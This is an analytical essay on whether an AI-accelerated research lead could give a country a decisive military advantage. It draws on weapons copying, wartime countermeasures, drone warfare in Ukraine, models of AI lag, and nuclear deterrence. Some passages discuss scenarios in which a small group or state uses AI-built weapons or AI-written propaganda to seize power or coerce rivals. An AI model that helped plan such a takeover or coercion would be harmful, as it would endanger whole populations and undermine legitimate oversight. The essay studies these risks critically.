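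Stolen information also helps some rivals more than others. In The Washington Post, the same two scholars write that the last 10 percent of the work on the F-117 accounted for 40 percent of the cost, so a rival already in those final stages might need only one stolen detail. The Soviet bomb fits this reasoning, since Kurchatov's physicists could understand and check what Fuchs sent.

The main historical test in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* compares Germany's copy of *Dreadnought* with China's attempt to match the F-22. Germany had barely a decade of serious experience with battleships, and its navy at first ignored intelligence about the new design. It still caught up in three to five years. At Jutland in 1916, British gunners hit with 2.45 percent of their shells and German gunners with 2.3 percent.

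The political scientist Robert Farley objected that *Dreadnought* mostly combined existing technologies, so it should have been easier to copy than stealth. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli replied that its turbines, guns and fire control were new or still in development, and that it was the most complex weapon of its day. Farley also pointed out in The Diplomat (2019) that many important weapons are much simpler than a stealth fighter. A wide range of industrialized countries can build cruise or ballistic missiles, for example. This second objection is stronger because a rival rarely needs to match the most complex weapon in the leader's arsenal.

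### China's progress to 2026

In 2019 the evidence supported Gilli and Gilli. The J-20 had entered service with underpowered engines and with features that made it easier to detect than the F-22. China had spent about $22 billion on combat aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015, and an advanced engine meant for the J-20 had exploded in a ground test. By the estimates Gilli and Gilli cite, each J-20 cost $100 million to $120 million, compared with $143 million for an F-22. That saving of 16 to 30 percent (they give 14 to 20) is modest for a country with so much stolen data.

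Since then, China has learned to build the aircraft in large numbers. OKDIARIO's *China ya produce más cazas furtivos que Estados Unidos y Rusia juntos* reports an estimate by Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research organization, that production rose from about 20 a year in 2020 to about 120 by the end of 2025. Business Standard's *How many stealth jets does China really have?* reports that one researcher is confident China had received about 500 by mid-2026. The United States built fewer than 200 F-22s, although it has many more F-35s. China also has a second stealth fighter in service, the J-35. Air Data News reports that China's next-generation prototypes began flying in December 2024 and that the Pentagon expects such aircraft in service by 2035.

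Engines remain the weak point. Domestic engines now power the J-20, but in late 2024 the Pentagon still listed its intended engine, the WS-15, among planned upgrades, according to Janes. In a later report quoted by FlightGlobal, the Pentagon said engine progress "will likely be gradual". As of mid-2026, there was no reliable public count of production aircraft with the WS-15.

So the theory explained the delay well but was less good at predicting how long the delay would matter. Gilli and Gilli wrote in The Diplomat in 2019 that coming second may be worth comparatively little, since a slight flaw can decide a contest between radar and stealth. But 500 slightly inferior fighters close to home can be a serious problem for an air force that has to cross the Pacific. Outsiders can't measure how stealthy the J-20 is, and it has never fought an F-22 or F-35.

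China's record is also a partial test of Horowitz's theory. China had plenty of money, and a stealth fighter demands less reorganization than a first aircraft carrier because it replaces an older fighter in an existing squadron. The theory therefore implies that China should have caught up sooner than it did, which suggests that it should give more weight to technical skill. *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026) notes that the Pentagon still sees China's buildup advancing despite purges of Chinese commanders and defense officials.

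### Beams and foil

A rival that can't copy a weapon may still defeat it. Serbia had no stealth aircraft in 1999, but it shot down an F-117 with a type of missile the Soviet Union introduced in the 1960s. The missile battery moved often, switched its targeting radar on only briefly, and had a long-wave radar, against which stealth shaping is less effective. This countermeasure was cheap, but it came fifteen years after the aircraft entered service.

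The British responded much faster in 1940, when German bombers used radio beams to find cities at night. A transmitter on the continent aimed a narrow beam over the target. Pilots heard dots on one side of the beam, dashes on the other, and a steady tone along the center. A second beam crossed the first near the point where they were supposed to release their bombs.

R. V. Jones, a physicist in British air intelligence, worked out that German bombers were navigating by radio beams from prisoners' conversations, papers in crashed aircraft and a decrypted Enigma message. A British plane found the beams on the night of June 21, 1940. Engineers first adapted hospital equipment to make noise on the German frequency, then built transmitters that imitated the dashes in the beam signal. They had these ready when the mass bombing of London began in September.

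German pathfinders also had a more accurate system. When they used it to lead the raid on Coventry on November 14, the first countermeasure failed because British jammers sent a tone of 1,500 hertz instead of 2,000, and filters in the German receivers removed it. The raid killed more than 500 people. The British had recovered a receiver eight days earlier from a bomber that crashed on the Dorset coast, and once they had examined it they could correct the tone. They countered a third system almost from its first large-scale use by rebroadcasting its signals through the BBC's television transmitter, which had stood idle since the war began. Germany had to equip and train bomber crews for each system, while Britain needed only a few transmitters.

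Foil strips for confusing radar were even cheaper, but Britain and Germany each feared to use them because the other side could copy them. Strips half as long as a radar's waves reflect them especially well, so strips of about 27 cm worked best against Germany's main gun-laying radar, which used waves of about 53 cm. A bundle of about 2,000 strips looked like a bomber on the screen. By July 1943 the German bomber force was weak enough for Britain to risk being copied. Britain sent 791 aircraft to Hamburg, using the strips, and lost 12, or 1.5 percent. At the earlier loss rate over the city, about 6 percent, it would have lost about 35 more.

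Germany changed its tactics within weeks after British bombers began dropping foil strips to confuse its radar. It sent day fighters to hunt by the light of searchlights and fires, and ground controllers broadcast the bombers' general course. It also equipped night fighters with a radar that used wavelengths several times longer, which the short strips barely affected. In October 1943, German bombers began dropping foil over England. On the night of March 30, 1944, German fighters and guns destroyed 95 of the 795 bombers sent to Nuremberg, about 12 percent, though moonlight and a long straight route helped them. The foil had kept British losses down for some months, but Britain then needed a way to counter the new radar.

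### Adaptation in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced unusually good figures for how quickly a countermeasure can take effect. The American Excalibur artillery shell uses GPS to steer itself to its target. According to Kyiv Post, a confidential Ukrainian study of nearly 3,000 shells found that 55 percent hit their targets in January 2023 and 6 percent in August. Russian jamming spread between those months. If the decline was steady, the hit rate halved about every two months.

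A gunner who had needed about two shells to hit a target now needed about seventeen. At roughly $100,000 a shell, the cost of each hit rose from under $200,000 to about $1.7 million. The study's data for the later months were incomplete, so the final figure is less certain than the trend. But The Japan Times (2024) reported that, according to two artillery commanders, Ukraine had stopped using such weapons because of the problem. A senior US official said the Pentagon had expected jamming to defeat some guided weapons, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russian electronic warfare jams some US weapons in Ukraine* (2024). Even so, the fix for the shell was not ready when the jamming began.

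Defenses already in service have countered some advanced weapons. Russia had promoted its Kinzhal missile as impossible to stop, but Ukraine began shooting it down in May 2023 with the American Patriot system, whose first version dates from the 1980s. The 2026 article *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* notes that Russia's hypersonic missiles have not been decisive. Ukraine intercepted many, and the rest did little more damage than ordinary ballistic missiles.

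Drones change fastest. Ruzic wrote in August 2026 that Russian engineers can observe a radar emission or heat signature and field a modification in response within weeks, and that Ukraine moves commercial technology into combat just as quickly. He gives no measured average, but if one cycle takes six weeks, an enemy can make about seventeen changes in two years. A British defense minister hopes to cut the time for a purchase from six years to two.

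Rivals have also copied weapons quickly when the hardware is simple. In 2024 Russia began using drones that trail a thin optical fiber back to the operator, so radio jamming has no effect on them. Ukraine had its own in combat by early 2025. Both sides now hang simple nets over roads to catch drones.

Russia kept improving its drones despite sanctions. Ruzic reports that the makers of the Lancet drone used smuggled Western parts, including Nvidia computer modules for targeting, and that a version shown in 2025 could fly for 50 minutes, twice as long as before. Both armies adapt quickly partly because they test weapons in combat every day. A country at peace would learn more slowly, and it couldn't counter a new submarine or missile shield by changing a circuit board.

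### What AI changes for the follower

AI would help both the leader and fast followers, rivals that copy or counter a breakthrough soon after it appears. An AI could reconstruct a design from photographs, wreckage and stolen files, search for its weak points, and propose many possible countermeasures. Like the Soviets after Hiroshima, a follower would also know that the weapon could be built. It could skip the leader's failures too. The United States spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic gun for ships before the Navy canceled it in 2021, and a rival that had waited would have saved that money.

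Gilli and Gilli thought in 2019 that AI could complement human creativity and intuition but not replace them. AI has since found new attacks on ciphers that experts had studied for years, so they now seem to have underestimated its ability to design. Their argument that tacit knowledge matters has held up better for physical work, since a rival with a perfect design for a turbine blade still has to learn to make a thousand of them without a flaw.

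Automated research could also make the leader's knowledge easier to steal. Gilli and Gilli quote former defense secretary Ashton Carter and his coauthors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". Human engineers keep much of their know-how in their heads, but AI systems doing the same work would leave a record of every design they tried, every test result and every reason for a change. A spy who copied those files would get much of what the Soviets had to learn for themselves.

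For countermeasures, the outcome depends on how fast each side responds to the other. Suppose the leader needs a weeks to restore a weapon that the rival has countered, and the rival then needs b weeks to counter the new version. The weapon works for this share of the time:

b / (a + b)

If each side takes four weeks to find an answer and two to install it, the weapon works half the time. If AI lets the leader find answers ten times faster, the leader's total time falls from 6 weeks to 2.4, and the weapon works 71 percent of the time. If the rival's AI also speeds up its search, but only fivefold, the rival's total falls to 2.8 weeks and the weapon works 54 percent of the time.

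The two weeks of installation account for most of that result. If both sides could install changes instantly, as with some software, the leader's weapon would work 91 percent of the time while only the leader had the AI, and 67 percent of the time after the rival got one half as good.

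## How large a research lead would be enough, and for how long?

A country can be years ahead in research and still have little time to use what it has learned. The size of its lead depends on how far behind the rival's AI is and how much AI speeds up research:

lead in research-years = AI lag in years × research speed-up

If the rival's AI is six months behind and AI makes research ten times faster, the leader is 0.5 × 10 = 5 research-years ahead. A research-year is the progress one year of research brought before AI. This assumes the rival follows the same path six months later. If the two countries started level in weapons research, the rival would make half a research-year at the old pace while it waited for better AI, so the lead would be 4.5 research-years.

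Five research-years is a large gap in knowledge, but the rival would still make each discovery only six months after the leader. If the leader needed four years to turn a discovery into a weapon, the rival would make the same discovery when the leader was an eighth of the way through that work.

The gap keeps widening if the rival never reaches the leader's pace. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) that a shortage of computing power might keep China from competing even if it had the same AI models as the United States. Suppose a rival runs the same AI on a fifth of the leader's computers. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation, progress rises with research effort to the power 0.75, so the rival would advance 5^0.75, or about 3.3, times more slowly. If the leader's research ran at ten times the old pace, the rival's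 would run at about three times the old pace, and each year the gap would widen by about seven years of research at the old pace.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research organization that combines many test results into one index of capability, reports that American companies have built every frontier AI model since 2023. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI also reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

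The table converts these lags into research-years.

| AI lag | Research twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Thirty times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.7 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 7 months | 1.2 | 5.8 | 17.5 |
| 14 months | 2.3 | 11.7 | 35 |

The lag in months depends on how it is measured. Open-weight models trailed by 8 points on the index, and the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. At that rate, an 8-point gap equals seven months rather than four. Measurement is difficult partly because the frontier moves in jumps as new models arrive. Analysts can compare the follower with the next frontier model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth line through all of them. The blogger scaling01 prefers the smooth line in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

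Other measures make the countries look closer. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. The lag could still be several months, because a difference in scores doesn't measure how long the follower will need to close it.

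All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test, but a company may use a better model in its own research for months before releasing it. How quickly armed forces adopt new systems could matter more than the AI lag. A country seven months behind in AI would still field a capability five months earlier if its armed forces took a year less to adopt it.

### When a lead opens a window

The advantage window depends on three lengths of time, counted from the leader's decision to build:

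window = rival's time to learn of the capability + rival's time to respond − leader's fielding time

If the result is zero or less, the rival is ready in time and there is no window. The numbers below are illustrative and are in years.

| Capability | Leader's fielding time | Rival's time to learn | Rival's time to respond | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret cipher break | 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 3.9 |
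| Missile shield without AI | 10 | 1 | 6 | None (rival is ready 3 years early) |
| Missile shield with AI on both sides | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The cipher window depends mostly on how long the secret lasts. Doubling the fielding time would shorten the window by only about five weeks. But if the rival's own AI found the same attack seven months later, and the rival saw that its messages were at risk, the window would shrink from 3.9 years to about 1.5.

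For the shield, the most important assumption is how much AI helps each side. In the example, AI cuts the leader's fielding time by 60 percent, from ten years to four, but the rival's response time by only a third, from six years to four. If AI cut both by 60 percent, the rival would need 2.4 years to respond and would be ready about seven months before the shield. There is little reason to expect AI to favor the builder of a shield so strongly, since the rival can respond with the kinds of missiles and decoys it already produces.

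The one-year window also disappears if the rival starts to respond as soon as the leader decides to build, which is possible if the leader announces the program.

If AI speeds up fielding and response on both sides, the time the rival takes to learn of the shield becomes the main limit on the leader's window. With fielding and response both ten times faster than without AI, the shield would take one year to field and the response would take 0.6 years. If the rival still needed a year to learn of the shield, the leader would have a window of 0.6 years, or about seven months. Even with an unlimited speed-up, the window could not exceed the year the rival took to learn of the shield.

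### What a twenty-year lead bought in 1991

A research lead is valuable only if the leader can achieve something while it lasts. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that the 1991 Gulf War shows what a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology is worth. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its defenses. The US-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, destroying more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and losing 31 of its own.

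Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough if AI improved very quickly. At a tenfold speed-up, a two-year lead would be worth 20 research-years. A three-month lead would need an eightyfold speed-up to be worth as much.

*Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) argued that technology alone could not explain the result of the 1991 Gulf War. US Marines fought in 1960s-era tanks without the Army's heat-sensing sights and modern armor, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did, even though they also faced Iraqi armored divisions that resisted. In exercises in the Mojave Desert, a highly skilled opposing force with simulated T-72s, the best tanks Iraq had, almost always beat American units equipped with the Army's newest tanks.

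Biddle argues that new technology let skilled attackers punish mistakes far more severely than before. Iraq's elite Republican Guard piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles made the tanks easy to see from thousands of meters away and barely slowed an American shell. At the Battle of 73 Easting, Iraqi observation posts also failed to warn the main force. Many crews seem to have mistaken the first explosions for an air raid and left their tanks for shelters. The Americans destroyed 113 armored vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire.

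Researchers later rebuilt part of the battle in a computer simulation and ran it again under different conditions.

| Change to the battle | Simulated US vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Iraqis receive a warning, but their positions stay poor | About 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly, but receive no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis dig in properly and receive a warning | Almost 50 |
| Iraqi mistakes remain, but Americans lack heat-sensing sights | 16 |
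| Iraqi mistakes remain, but Americans lack the sights and control of the air | 40 |
| Iraqi mistakes remain, but the American formation is strung out | More than 25 |

The simulated Americans lost about as many vehicles when the Iraqis corrected both mistakes as when the Americans lacked both technical advantages. Skill and enemy error therefore mattered as much as technology, at least in this simulation of a single battle. But Aschenbrenner's view gets some support from the runs in which the Iraqis corrected only one mistake, because the Americans still annihilated them with few losses. Biddle infers that a defender can get away with fewer mistakes as the attacker's weapons improve, so a much larger lead than that of 1991 might require more skill from the defender than any army could achieve.

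The comparison with a future great-power war has two larger problems. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition had already built its advanced weapons and trained people to use them. A country that gained 20 research-years in a laboratory would still have to build the weapons and train its forces.

### Kokotajlo's picture of 2040

In 2020 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described a conventional war in about 2040 to illustrate the weapons that a 20-year lead might provide. He thought the greatest gains would come from command and control. If an army gathered information and issued orders much faster than its enemy, it could slip through gaps in the enemy's defenses, while the enemy fired at places the army had already left. He also imagined rifles that aim themselves, swarms of explosive drones, civilian trucks that launch and recharge the drones, and rockets that could land drones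 or troops almost anywhere with about twenty minutes' warning.

Kokotajlo thought that AI that was good at engineering, without being "godlike", could produce these weapons quickly. The resulting lead might let a small group take over the world. He acknowledged that he was not a military expert and would probably drop a third of the list if he became one. A nuclear-armed enemy might mistake his rockets for a nuclear attack, so he suggested using them only against countries without nuclear weapons, or launching them one at a time.

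Some of his forecast came true early. Explosive drones in Ukraine can cost less than a tenth of the $10,000 he assumed, and in 2025 a senior Ukrainian lawmaker said drones caused about 70 percent of the casualties on both sides. Ukraine also used trucks to carry drones close to Russian air bases. But both armies had drones, so neither gained the one-sided advantage he described. One side would gain that advantage only if it had most of what he listed while the other still fought with the weapons of 2020.

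### Stronger powers that did not get their way

Better weapons have often failed to bring victory. An opinion article in Common Dreams cites the Vietnamese who endured heavy American bombing, the Iraqi insurgents who used roadside bombs against American troops, and the Taliban, who outwaited the occupying army. These wars are imperfect tests of how much a technological lead helps. The Soviet Union gave North Vietnam modern anti-aircraft missiles, which narrowed the gap in the air war. In all three wars, the United States was also trying to keep a friendly government in power, a task for which better weapons are of limited use.

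The United States did not occupy Iran in the 2026 war. Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) reports that the United States carried out more than 13,000 strikes in 39 days, while Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. American losses were low, at seven service members killed. Yet more than two months after the fighting stopped, the Iranian government, which had no nuclear weapons, was still in power and still tightly controlled the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States had not achieved its objectives.

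### Official forces that fall behind

In *Accelerating tech progress + slow military procurement → cheap decisive strategic advantage*, Tom Davidson of the AI research organization Forethought argues that a technological gap can also open inside the leading country. If technology advanced thirty times faster than before, a three-year procurement delay would leave the armed forces with equipment that was 90 years out of date at the earlier pace of progress (he rounds this to 100). He suggests that a company, or a government group that bypassed normal procurement, might then defeat the US military with a hundredth of its budget, or about $10 billion instead of $1 trillion.

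Davidson's calculation treats a year of research as if it produced a year's worth of finished equipment, but the rogue group would also have to test and build its weapons. The 12-year program in the earlier example spends half its time on research and engineering. A thirtyfold speed-up would cut that half from six years to 0.2, but testing and production would still take six. By Davidson's arithmetic, the group's own weapons would be 180 research-years out of date when they entered service.

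He also gives no evidence that $10 billion would be enough. That sum would buy about 3,300 orbiting interceptors at $3 million each, a price based on Starlink satellites, which is enough to cover two solid-fuel missiles launched together. Older weapons would remain dangerous, since a warhead from the 1970s can still destroy a city. The group would also have to hide its factories and tests from a government that could send the police.

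His argument works better for software. A company with the best AI might find a way into military networks within days, while the armed forces took a year to install the repairs. Davidson proposes three remedies:

- Make military procurement much faster, probably by automating it.
- Delay rapid technological progress until procurement is both fast and safe.
- Watch more closely for secret weapons projects.

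Automating procurement would not build test ranges or factories. Davidson acknowledges that faster military adoption of AI goes against the instincts of many people who work on AI safety.

### Rivals with and without strong AI

A rival's own AI affects how quickly it can respond. In the shield example, the window is one year if both sides have AI. If only the leader had AI, its fielding time would still fall to four years, but the rival's response would take six, and the window would grow to three years.

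The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* applies similar reasoning to nuclear-armed states. Its author thinks nuclear weapons mainly give a state time, which is useful only if the state can use AI to make its second-strike force harder to destroy.

| Rival | Its position | Could a leader with much better AI overcome its deterrent? |
|---|---|---|
| China | About 600 warheads and a strong AI industry | Probably not, because China could keep improving its forces |
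| Russia | A large and varied arsenal, but almost no ability to compete in AI | Perhaps eventually, through economic decline and political collapse |
| Smaller nuclear powers | Fewer warheads and more dependence on other countries | More easily, through economic pressure or a disarming strike |

The judgment about China is the most persuasive, since even a modest improvement in its forces could leave an attacker too unsure of success to strike. The essay's case against Russia is weaker. As long as companies keep releasing open-weight models, Russia could download ones that are only about four months behind the frontier, though it would need enough computers to run them. China might also supply it with models and computers, as the essay acknowledges. And economic decline doesn't disarm a nuclear state, as Russia showed by keeping its nuclear weapons through the Soviet collapse.

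*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also describes a slower way to use a lead. The leading state could demand one small concession at a time, each too minor to justify nuclear war, while AI-written propaganda persuaded the rival's elite that resistance was hopeless. This would not require a disarming strike, but nobody can reliably predict which demand would provoke nuclear war. A rival with good AI advisers might also be harder to manipulate.

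### Rivals may act before the lead exists

A rival that expects to lose its deterrent may attack before that happens. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that scholars since Thucydides have regarded shifts in power as a cause of war. AI makes such shifts hard to judge because governments can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and two countries may each believe they would win. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller writes that fear of an AI-enabled first strike could prompt a preventive attack even if such a strike were technically impossible.

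Three estimates by Delaney, multiplied together, give about a 25 percent chance that attacks or threats of this kind would slow American AI. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months, through cyberattacks, sabotage or even missile strikes. He then gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The figures are personal judgments, and he expects some of them to affect one another, since China would be less likely to attack if it thought the United States would retaliate.

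Even a six-month delay would remove most of the present lead. If China were seven months behind and kept working during the delay, its lag would fall to one month. At a tenfold speed-up, the American lead would shrink from 5.8 research-years to 0.8. Delaney notes that China might also expect to copy American advances quickly, especially if it could steal the models, and would then have less reason to risk a war by attacking.
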